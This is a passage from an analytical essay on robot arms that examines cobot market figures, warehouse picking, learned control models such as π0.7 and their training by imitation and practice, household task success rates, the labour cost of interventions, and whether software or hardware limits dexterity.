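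Sales have been much smaller than that. Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, owns Universal Robots and reports its revenue together with that of MiR, which makes mobile robots. *Teradyne Robotics revenue rises 33% year over year in Q2* (Wessling, 2026) gives annual revenue of $311 million in 2021, $326 million in 2022, $304 million in 2023 and $293 million in 2024. The article attributes these figures to the whole group, but they look like those of Universal Robots alone, since the group's 2022 revenue was higher.

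ABI Research estimates that Universal Robots had about 50% of the cobot market up to 2022. If so, the market for cobot arms was worth roughly $650 million that year, fourteen years after the first one went on sale. That is about 4% of what the IFR says industrial robot installations are now worth.

Teradyne Robotics laid off 14% of its workforce because revenue growth had not matched expectations, according to *Teradyne Robotics lays off another 14% of workforce* (Crowe, 2025). It had already cut 10% of its staff about nine months before.

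Business has since picked up. The group made a profit in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $96 million, its best third quarter so far, according to *Teradyne (NASDAQ: TER) revenue jumps 70%* (Walen, 2026). But its revenue was already $89 million in the third quarter of 2022, according to *Teradyne's robotics group makes $89M in Q3* (Wessling and Crowe, 2022), so it grew 8% in four years, before adjusting for inflation. Worldwide installations of industrial robots grew 9% in the three years to 2025, so the group that owns the best-known cobot maker has done no better than the ordinary robot market.

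One company's revenue can understate a whole market. Established robot makers now sell cobots too, and Universal Robots may well have lost share to them since 2022. Falling prices would also hold down its revenue even if it sold more arms. But the figures do rule out a rush of small firms to Universal Robots, which had the biggest head start.

The recent recovery doesn't seem to come from small firms either. Teradyne's management reported strong interest in early 2026 from e-commerce, electronics manufacturing and semiconductor customers, according to The Robot Report. Wessling reports that by the second quarter, electronics manufacturing and semiconductors were the fastest-growing parts of the robot business, and that the chief executive expected AI data centre construction to keep driving sales. JARA also expects growth partly because of AI-related investment.

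So AI is already increasing demand for robots, but largely because robots are used to make the chips and circuit boards it runs on. Sales of robots that use AI themselves are much smaller. AI-related products made up just over 8% of Teradyne's robot sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 6% a quarter earlier, according to Zacks' *Teradyne Drives Robotics Growth With AI* (2026). Teradyne's robot revenue that quarter was around $75 million, so these products brought in about $6 million.

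### Why easy programming wasn't enough

ABI Research blames a shortage of system integrators willing to take small jobs. Integrators who work with the big robot brands earn most of their money from service contracts, not installation. A large plant has dozens of robots to service, while a small firm has one or two, so a site with one cheap arm is hardly worth visiting. Universal Robots made this worse in a way by designing arms with parts that are easy to replace, which limits what an integrator can charge for a repair.

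The variety of jobs adds to the difficulty. Universal Robots supplies the arm, and partner companies build products around it for welding, picking or stacking boxes. An engineer who can install one partner's welding product may not know how to maintain another's picking product. By contrast, an integrator for a traditional brand can train its staff once on a fairly standard machine and sell the same service to all its clients.

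The large robot makers could train more integrators for small sites, but ABI Research sees little reason for them to do so while cobots bring in only a marginal share of their revenue. These makers sell cobots mainly to factories that already own their robots. ABI Research expects those customers to have all the cobots they need soon, because a cobot is too slow, weak and imprecise to replace an ordinary industrial arm.

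All of this supports the view that integration cost, not AI, keeps small firms out. But those who believe the capability-gap argument can reasonably reply that cobots made it easier to tell an arm where to move but didn't let it see. A firm with varied work still needs something to hold each part in place, or a camera and software to interpret the images.

ABI Research's own account strongly supports this reply. The firm says that machine-vision systems for picking mixed goods offer "dramatic advantages—when they work", but that technicians regularly have to reset them and correct their labels for the objects in view. Fixing these faults takes an engineer who knows both the product and its software, and a firm with one arm doesn't employ such an engineer. Unreliable perception therefore causes part of what ABI Research describes as a shortage of integrators. A vision system that rarely failed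 would need fewer visits, so more integrators could afford to serve small sites.

Even with better perception, someone still has to install the cell and come out when a cable breaks, and the fee for one arm is still small. ABI Research suggests teleoperation as a stopgap, with a remote operator correcting the arm when it gets stuck. This saves engineers' visits but adds a wage to the running costs.

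Cobots were a fair test of whether easier programming alone would open the small-firm market to robot arms, and it did not. They provide little evidence about whether learned control would do so.

### Learned picking in warehouses

Warehouses are a better place to look for the effect of improved perception. A warehouse robot may have to pick up thousands of different packages in no particular order, which scripted control handles badly. The other conditions are favourable, since the work goes on for many hours a day, a dropped parcel usually does little harm, and a large operator can install the same system at many sites.

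Robots have mainly become better at working out the shape and position of packages from camera images and choosing where to grip them. Ambi Robotics, a Californian company that makes parcel-sorting robots, trained a robot foundation model called PRIME-1 on 20 million images from its own machines in American warehouses. The company says the model speeds up deployment and makes perception, picking and quality control more reliable. The claim is plausible because the model learned from the same kind of work it now does, though Ambi has a commercial interest in making it.

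The training data also give a rough idea of how big this business was. The images came from more than 150,000 hours of operation, which Ambi Robotics compares to one robot working around the clock for 17 years. If a robot works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, that is a year's work for fewer than 40 robots. The company may have had more robots than that, since it may not have used all of their data. Even so, a year's work for 40 robots is small beside that of the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories install each year.

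Amazon is the most important case, because few companies have more parcels to move or more money to spend on moving them. Łysoń (2026) reports in *Amazon ma już milion robotów* that the company now has a million robots and wants to use their experience to train others. A million is about a fifth of the number of industrial robots in the world's factories. But that figure includes robots of every type, so it doesn't show how many of them pick things up.

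Amazon's recent record with robot arms is mixed. In October 2025 the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, as one of its newest technologies for warehouse work. According to an update dated 25 February 2026, now at the top of Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), the company no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, but the underlying technology will continue to support employees elsewhere in its network.

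That was about four months after the launch. Amazon didn't explain the decision in its update, and companies often drop a machine and reuse its parts, so this isn't good evidence that robot arms can't do the work. It does show that a launch announcement is weak evidence of lasting use, even when a company develops the machine for itself without an outside integrator.

Amazon has meanwhile kept improving its wheeled robots. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, part of a €10 billion investment in the company's European warehouses. Better AI makes both wheeled robots and arms more useful, so an operator won't necessarily use it for picking.

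Success in warehouses would also be only partial evidence that arms would succeed in kitchens and homes. A warehouse arm has to put a parcel in the right place, roughly the right way up, while a kitchen arm would have to cut, pour, stir and wipe, often with wet or hot things. A home would also have far less work for an arm than two shifts a day. Warehouses may matter more as a source of training data, if training there helps arms work elsewhere.

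### When several obstacles stand in the way

A job goes to a robot only if the robot can do it, the installation is cheap enough, and the job offers enough hours of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots can do 10% of jobs, installation is cheap enough for 20%, and 20% offer enough hours. If these conditions are independent, only 0.4% of jobs meet all three.

Making installation cheap everywhere would raise that fivefold, to 2%. Making robots able to do everything would raise it tenfold, to 4%. Doing both would raise it fiftyfold, to 20%. So a disappointing result from cobots doesn't show that better AI would disappoint too. But AI that improved robots' abilities without making them cheaper to install might open much less of the market than its supporters expect.

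In practice, these conditions tend to occur together. Car plants have repetitive work, long hours and engineers on site, and they already own many robots. The jobs that robots can't yet do are more often in places with short hours and no engineers, so better ability alone would probably bring less than the tenfold increase in the example. Warehouses are an exception because they handle varied objects but also have long hours and plenty of money. If perception is the main obstacle, picking arms should spread in warehouses years before they reach restaurants or homes.

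## What can learned control do that scripted control cannot?

Kitchens and bedrooms defeat scripted control in several ways, and learned control has begun to overcome them.

### Why a scripted arm fails in a kitchen

Suppose an engineer programs an arm to put a mug in a dishwasher. The program is a list of positions for the arm to move through, with commands to close the gripper at one and open it at another. If somebody leaves the mug five centimetres too far left, the gripper misses it.

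A camera can solve that problem. Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, and software that has a model of the mug can estimate them from an image and shift the programmed motion to match. Factories do this with known parts. But a household owns dozens of differently shaped dishes, some stacked or lying on their sides, and the free space in the dishwasher changes with every dish loaded. The engineer would have to write a rule for each combination.

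Cloth and food are harder still. Six numbers can't describe a crumpled shirt, which can lie in endless shapes, with most of its surface hidden from the camera. It also changes shape whenever the gripper pulls on it. Weave, whose robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, wrote in an article for Physical Intelligence (2026), a developer of robot foundation models, that one slightly misplaced corner can affect the quality of the final fold.

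Contact is another difficulty. An arm that wipes a table has to press on it. If the table is a few millimetres lower than the program assumes, the cloth misses it, and if it is a few millimetres higher, the arm pushes much too hard. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), points out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. That helps explain why wheeled robots have spread faster than arms.

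Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders, wrote in the same Physical Intelligence article that traditional automation was often too rigid for the variety of items, packaging and machinery in this work. Engineers could spend more hours adding rules for new cases, but learned control improves as the company collects more data.

### From camera images to motion

Physical Intelligence released a model called π∗0.6 ("pi star 0.6") in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how it controls a pair of arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. The control cycle goes like this:

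1. The model receives images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. It also receives the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. A vision-language model, which has already trained on images and text from the web, interprets all this and writes out the next small step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network called the action expert produces a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for each second of motion.
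4. The arms carry out the motion, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle begins again.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. This helps because there is often more than one good way to do a task. If half the people in the training data went round a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged their motions would drive the gripper into the bottle. Refining from a random start lets the model produce one route or the other.

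In Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, each sequence has 50 commands, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The arm carries out only 15 to 25 of them before starting a new sequence. If a cup slips, the next images show it lying on the counter, and the next sequence can start from there.

### Learning from demonstrations, then from practice

The training begins with imitation. People control the arms by teleoperation while the system records camera images and motions, and the model learns to predict what the person did next. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, then added demonstrations of the particular task.

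A robot trained only by imitation can at best match the people it copies. Its errors also build up, because a small mistake leaves the arm in a position that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another.

Amin and colleagues therefore let the robot practise. It attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes. Each attempt loses one point per time step, plus a large penalty if it fails. A second model, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score, V, from the camera images. For an attempt that is going to succeed, V is minus the number of steps left.

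The value function makes it possible to judge a stretch of motion before the task is over. Over N steps, the advantage of what the robot did is

A = (points scored during those N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the shirt slips instead and the new prediction is 90 steps, the advantage is −50 − 90 + 100 = −40.

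The main model then trains on all the attempts, good and bad. Each stretch of an attempt has a text label, which is "Advantage: positive" if A is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is deployed, its instructions include the positive label, so the model produces the kind of motion that had that label in training.

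Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and at a difficult laundry task, and roughly halved their failures. After practice, they succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the difficult laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured on button-up shirts. The time limits were generous, at 200 seconds for a T-shirt or an espresso, 500 for a button-up shirt and 600 for a cardboard box. Most of the failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

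The researchers also tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Every test used the same orange T-shirt, laid flat in a position that had often led to the fault, so the result shows that practice can fix a known fault but is little evidence of how the robot would handle other clothes. Longer runs give a better idea of robustness. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

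This practice adds to the work of setting up a robot. Each round of training on boxes used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with a person ready to step in. If every attempt ran for the full ten minutes, each of the two rounds took 160 hours of robot time. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene. Published speeds can leave this labour out. *SOP* (2026), which covers another system for improving robots through practice, measures output without counting the time operators spend setting up between trials.

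### What robots can do around the house

Rivière and Denain's review, published in February 2026, sorts robot tasks into five grades. For each task, they looked at the best robot of any shape and its reliability, speed, cost and transfer (success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data).

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
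- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, but in few places or under narrow conditions.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

None of the household tasks in the review reached the last two grades. These are its findings for the four most relevant ones:

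| Task | Grade | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items (Physical Intelligence); 99.4% on napkins (Dyna) | About 5 times slower than a person on towels, at least 10 times on jeans; Dyna at about 60% of human speed on napkins | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies show videos at up to 10 times real speed | Some success in new homes with new items |
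| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | About 40% slower than a person at loading a dishwasher (Figure) | Some cleaning in new homes; different amounts of dirt untested |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear for most robots | 2.5 times slower than a person at making a sandwich | None shown for new recipes |

The grades are two researchers' judgements, and much of their evidence comes from companies' own videos and claims. They are still more useful than a single success rate, because they also reflect the parts of a job that no robot has tried. Figure's humanoid robot loaded plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, but it didn't handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan. No robot combined these skills to clean a whole kitchen after a meal.

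Dyna Robotics, an American company, had the best evidence of sustained work. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, and its 99.4% success rate means only about five came out wrong. But it folded only about 35 napkins an hour. If that is 60% of human speed, the person in the comparison takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for laundry staff. Dyna's robot later folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry, and 99% passed the quality check. Each napkin or towel is nearly identical to the next, so this work is closer to a factory job than to folding a family's laundry.

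Cooking got the lowest grade partly because mistakes such as burning an onion are hard to undo, whereas a robot that drops a sock can pick it up and try again. Rivière and Denain also set a demanding test, which required the robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. In the demos they reviewed of the most capable cooking robots, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

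### Transfer to new homes, tasks and robots

A home robot needs to transfer its skills to new objects and rooms more than a factory robot does, because its owner won't want to retrain it after buying new pans. Rivière and Denain found that transfer was the main bottleneck and that few companies had demonstrated it, except in laundry and tidying. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, trained on data from about 104 homes, did almost as well in new homes as a model that had been trained in them.

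π0.7, which came out two months after the review, went further. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report that success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60–80% for new tasks or for tasks on a robot that had never done them.

In tests, the robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or cleaning up a spill, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed them much more reliably than its predecessors did.

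The robot handled short new tasks better than long ones. It could push down the plunger of a French press or scoop rice into a cooker without any training data for those tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. But it could load the air fryer if a person talked it through with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used these coaching sessions to train a model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach. A buyer could perhaps teach a robot new jobs this way without programming or teleoperating it.

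For transfer between robots, the researchers took a shirt-folding skill learned mostly on small, light arms and tried it on a pair of much larger, heavier ones. They had no laundry data from the larger robot. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, tried the same task on the same robot for the first time and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model therefore matched skilled people at operating an unfamiliar machine, which is a long way from matching a person folding a shirt by hand. (That the experts failed one time in five also suggests that better AI isn't the only thing missing.)

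Two findings help explain where this transfer comes from. Ai and colleagues labelled the training data with its speed, quality and mistakes, which let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. Adding lower-quality laundry data kept improving the model when the data was labelled, but could make it worse when it wasn't. In another test, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks reduced performance on new tasks far more than removing a random 20%. This suggests that variety matters as well as quantity, and varied data is expensive to collect.

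A single π0.7 model also matched the specialised π∗0.6 models at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with no extra training for each task. It did so partly by learning from data recorded in the specialised models' practice sessions. Someone still had to run those sessions, but every robot that uses the single model can now benefit from them.

It's hard to know how new a task is to a model. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that it may include related skills. This hardly matters to a buyer, as long as the dataset also covers the buyer's kitchen. It matters more for predicting how well a model will do jobs unlike any that anyone has recorded.

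π0.7 has also filled some of the gaps in cooking. It peeled carrots and cucumbers, sliced a zucchini and, with coaching, toasted a bagel. These are still separate skills rather than a meal, so the review's grade for cooking would probably not change, but the claim that people have to do all the preparation is out of date.

### Results from the second half of 2026

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it completed 56% of tasks (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). It succeeded in 67% of attempts to make a bed but only 40% of attempts to tidy toys, perhaps because toys vary in shape more than beds do.

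This is an advance on the evidence in the February review, which found no sign that Figure's robot could tidy outside a controlled setting. Thirty homes is also a much broader test than four kitchens and two bedrooms. The result is lower than π0.7's 60–80% on new tasks, but the robots, tasks and scoring all differ, so it doesn't show that Helix is worse. Together, the figures suggest that good robots now succeed somewhat more often than they fail in a new home or on a new task.

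Reliability can be far higher on a single familiar task. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a September report on software for training robots, cites a companion study that compared training methods for towel folding. Every version used the same Nvidia model, GR00T N1.5, and a training set of 972 recorded attempts. With imitation alone, the robot succeeded 62.1% of the time and made 18 attempts an hour. Success rose to 99.4% and the pace to 32 an hour when training also used a reward model, which scores progress through the task, to help set how much the robot learned from each recording. With a different reward model, success was only 78.5%, so the details of the method matter a good deal. The study doesn't give the number of test attempts, but if 99.4% is simply successes divided by attempts, there were at least about 150.

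Newer models also outperform older ones. In the same report, GR00T N1.5 averaged 57% across five tasks, including loading a drawer and stacking blocks, and its successor, GR00T N1.7, averaged 88%.

Since October 2026, robot makers have been able to apply for access to a trial service from Physical Intelligence that lets them upload their own data, adapt the company's latest models and run them over the internet. This lowers the cost of learned control more than it extends its abilities. A small robotics company no longer has to train a foundation model, but it still has to collect data for its own job, and that data can improve results a lot. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave's robots to the early training of π0.6, interventions per load of laundry fell by half.

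Laundry is not yet a solved problem. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still treated folding a single towel as news and as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

### Do robots fail at 88% of household tasks?

A much bleaker figure has had wide publicity. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists among its highlights that "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks", compared with 89.4% in simulation. HAI's summary for general readers, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), repeats the 12% figure and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

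News outlets interpreted this as a drop in performance between the laboratory and the home. In *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper, 吴 (2026) wrote that the success rate of humanoid robots drops from 89.4% in simulation to about 12% in real homes, and described the 77-percentage-point difference as performance that had evaporated. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* correctly names the two tests behind the figures but puts them under the heading "Great in the lab, lost in the living room".

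In fact, both figures come from simulation. The body of the AI Index chapter makes this clear:

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR-1K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Simulated | Simulated homes |
| Tasks | 18 short ones, such as picking up or stacking objects | Long household activities that people said they wanted help with |
| Movement | Handling objects | Handling objects and moving around the home |
| Best result | 89.4% | 12.4% of tasks completed in full |

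The best results also came from different systems. The EquAct method led on RLBench after learning from 100 demonstrations per task. The 12.4% was the winning score in a 2025 contest, so it predates both π0.7 and Helix 2.5. The winning team met about 26% of the goals within the tasks, but the 12.4% counts only tasks the robot fully finished.

The two numbers therefore can't show how much performance drops when a robot moves from simulation to a real home. They mostly suggest that long chores are much harder than short ones. If a chore had 19 short steps and a robot succeeded at each one 89.4% of the time, it would complete the whole chore 0.894^19, or 12%, of the time. The match with the contest result is a coincidence, since the tests use different tasks and robots, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without any difference between simulation and reality.

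Figure's 56% is a better guide to what a robot can do in an unfamiliar home, because it comes from physical robots in actual homes. It may still overstate how well a robot would do housework as a whole, since Figure chose the tasks and a family would want many others.

### Why long chores need very reliable steps

If a chore has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the chore, the chance of finishing is p^n. This assumes that failures are independent. For a chore with 20 steps, that gives:

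| Success at each step | Success at the whole chore |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A robot that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would thus fail at nearly one chore in five. The success rate per step can also be estimated from the overall rate. The towel-folding task in *FluxVLA Engine* has eight stages. If they were equally hard, an overall success rate of 62.1% would mean about 94% per stage, and 99.4% would mean about 99.9%. The improvement would then have required eliminating nearly all the errors at each stage.

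A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long chore. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the robot can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, then each step eventually succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of finishing the 20-step chore rises from 12% to 82%, even though the robot's individual movements are no better. Ultra found that π0.6 recovered from unusual situations more intelligently than earlier models did. The ability to retry is also why robots that often fail at first can earn a fairly good grade at tidying bedrooms, while a robot with the same skill would do worse at cooking, where the food keeps heating during the second attempt.

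### What each failure costs

When a robot can't recover, a person has to step in. Suppose a robot does 60 tasks an hour, each of which would take a person one minute, and every failure takes two minutes of someone's time.

| Success rate | Interventions an hour | Person's time per hour | Share of labour removed (f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30 | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 90% | 6 | 12 minutes | 80% |
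| 99% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.12 minutes | 99.8% |

At a 50% success rate the robot saves no labour, because fixing its failures takes as long as doing all the work by hand. At 56%, Helix's score in unfamiliar homes, it would save 12% of the labour on these assumptions. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the helper's time to a tenth, so one person could look after about 50 robots instead of five, if they didn't all get stuck at once. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only about another minute an hour. That last improvement matters more where a failure breaks something or hurts someone, because the harm is then far greater than two minutes of lost time.

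Interventions also interrupt the robot's work. Falkoff (2025), an investor in robotics companies, points out in *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* that the return on a robot usually depends on how much work it gets through, and that time spent on errors "destroys throughput".

Learned control has come close to full autonomy in work for paying customers. Weave's robot at a San Francisco laundry, running π0.6, worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). A remote specialist helped for the remaining time, nearly five minutes an hour.

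How much labour this saves depends on the robot's speed. If the robot were as fast as a person, nearly five minutes of help an hour would leave a saving of 92%. If it were five times slower, as Rivière and Denain estimate for Physical Intelligence's robots with towels, it would do only 12 minutes' worth of human work in an hour, and the same help would cut the saving to 60%. At ten times slower the saving would be 20%, and at twelve and a half times slower there would be none. Rivière and Denain argue that speed is not the main bottleneck, because a robot can work 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. That is right for a robot that needs no help, but a slow robot with a helper on call can take more labour than it saves.

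Warehouse packing looks better on this measure. Ultra's robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon reports that it packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. If the autonomy figure is a share of time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. A robot that needed this little help would remove about 93% of the labour even if it worked at half the speed of a person.

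A business can keep a remote team on call to help when a robot fails, and spread the team's cost over many robots. In a home, the person who steps in might be the owner, who bought the robot to avoid the work. If the robot did ten chores a day, the household would deal with four or five failures daily at a 56% success rate, one a day at 90%, and about three a month at 99%.

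## Is the missing part software or hardware?

A robot may drop a plate because it chose the wrong motion or because its gripper could not hold the plate. Better AI can correct bad choices of motion but can only partly make up for a bad gripper.

Most of the experts who argue about which problem matters more have something to sell. Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots. Rodney Brooks, who doubts that today's humanoids will become dexterous, builds wheeled warehouse robots. Ken Goldberg, who thinks data is the bottleneck, co-founded Ambi Robotics, which collects a lot of it.

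### The case for software

Levine, who is also a professor at Berkeley, told the podcaster Patel in 2025 that today's AI doesn't push robot hardware to its limit (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*). He worries about the reliability and cost of hardware, but largely because cheap, reliable robots would let him collect more data. His median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself was five years, or about 2030.

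An essay for investors by Colossus reaches the same conclusion from the business record. Over a decade, investors put $26 billion into American companies to take robots into new markets, but few of those robots got past pilot tests. Most of the start-ups had concentrated on hardware, so Colossus concluded that "the real bottleneck is software". But the failed pilot tests don't show that software was the problem, because a robot that was fragile or that few people wanted would also have stalled there. The essay's own example of success, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had simpler software than its rivals. The Roomba wandered at random while its rivals tried to map the room, and it cost less than a tenth as much.

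Tests that change only a robot's software are better evidence. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model learned to fold children's shirts and could handle unfamiliar colours and sizes. But Colossus reports that the model often failed if the shirt was face down or turned 180 degrees, because neither case was in the training data. The arms could presumably have made the necessary motions.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives a clearer comparison. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had published 15 challenges for home robots, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's latest model, trained on these chores, succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard vision-language model trained on the same chores, but without the company's earlier robot data, never succeeded.

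So software was clearly holding these arms back in 2025, but hardware could become the main obstacle later. Levine himself expects better AI to push hardware to its limits.

### Can a $3,000 arm do the work?

Levine also argues that better control makes hardware cheaper, because an arm that can see and correct its own errors doesn't need such precise parts.

He illustrated the fall in prices with three robots he had used. In 2014 he worked with a PR2, a research robot that cost $400,000. When he started his laboratory at Berkeley, he bought arms for $30,000 each. The arms at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000 each, and he thinks manufacturers could make them for a small fraction of that.

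These prices look about right. Colossus gives the same price for the PR2, and the $30,000 arm is at the bottom of the range that Tibbo gave for factory arms in 2016. The best check on the $3,000 arm is a similar one that Anvil Robotics sells for $5,000 with a gross margin of 20–30%, according to Asplund's interview, *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*. That arm therefore costs $3,500 to $4,000 to make, and Anvil has made only a couple of hundred robots.

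But the PR2 was a complete robot with two arms and a wheeled base, so its price isn't comparable to the price of one arm. The price of a single arm fell tenfold, from $30,000 to $3,000, and part of that fall probably comes from buying a less capable arm. The lower price still supports Levine's point if the less capable arm can do the job, and Physical Intelligence's arms have made espresso for 13 hours straight.

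A cheap arm could pay for itself in the small workshop from the break-even example, where the savings were worth $34,000 in today's money. A $3,000 arm with $10,000 of integration would cost $13,000. Replacing the arm every two years would bring the total over eight years to only about $19,000 in today's money. But if integration still cost $100,000, the workshop would lose money even if the arm were free.

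Brooks doubts that prices can keep falling like this for robots that lift real loads. He thinks today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so prices might fall to a quarter of what they are now, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Software can make an arm more careful with a heavy pot, but the arm still needs motors strong enough to lift it.

Xia, who runs Anvil, replies that most manual work is light. Factory arms may lift 30 to 50 kg, but a person can hold 5 kg at arm's length for only a couple of minutes. Folding laundry takes far less strength than that. Cooking might take more, since a pot holding five litres of water weighs over 5 kg.

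A home robot also has to survive collisions. Many factory arms have gearboxes that concentrate the force of a collision on tiny teeth, which can break. That is acceptable in a factory cell, where the arm shouldn't hit anything, but an arm that wipes tables and reaches into cupboards will hit things all the time. Xia therefore thinks varied work needs differently designed arms, though he has a commercial interest in them.

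### Can robots do without touch?

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, makes the best-known case that hardware matters. He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but points out that engineers first had to put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, usually split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that keep speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

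He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. A video of a hand shows where the fingers go but leaves out most of what the person feels. If that information is essential, more video won't teach a robot to be dexterous.

Brooks supports this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

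She did eventually light the match without feeling in her fingertips, though that feeling seems to have made her faster and more reliable at this task. A robot without any force sensing might do worse, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the effort in her muscles.

Brooks also quotes Holson on the limits of teaching robots by teleoperation. The operator usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson guessed that the robots were accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, so impressive laundry videos might be weak evidence that robots can do harder chores. Holson chose many of his 15 challenges because he thought they would need something better.

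Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. A wrist camera can reveal force indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for instance, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening.

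A robot can use a key or spread peanut butter without touch sensors, at least sometimes. Cameras help less when the gripper is out of sight, as in Brooks's example of feeling for the right object in the inside pocket of a bag.

Touch might also make the robots more reliable. They failed at about half of their attempts, and better sensors might have prevented some of those failures, but so might more training. Xia expects force sensing of some kind to help raise success rates from 80–95% to 99.99%. He says some research projects have had better results with force sensors, but most developers use cameras because a camera costs about $12 and a force sensor has traditionally cost a couple of thousand dollars. Adding a $2,000 sensor to a $3,000 arm would raise its price by two-thirds. Xia thinks the sensors are expensive partly because nobody has needed them in large numbers, so a bigger market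 for arms could bring their price down.

Physical Intelligence's robot was physically unable to do two of the hardest challenges, and better AI would not have helped. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and turn it the right way out, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. The company hoped to fix the sleeve problem with its next gripper, so some hardware limits may be fairly easy to remove.

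The most common robot hand is still the two-fingered gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s. Hands with jointed fingers have proved much harder to build, and Brooks says nobody has made them strong and durable enough for real industrial work. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of the two-fingered gripper. A factory can choose the one that suits its product, but a kitchen robot would have to handle everything with one gripper or keep changing tools.

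Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

### The 100,000-year data gap

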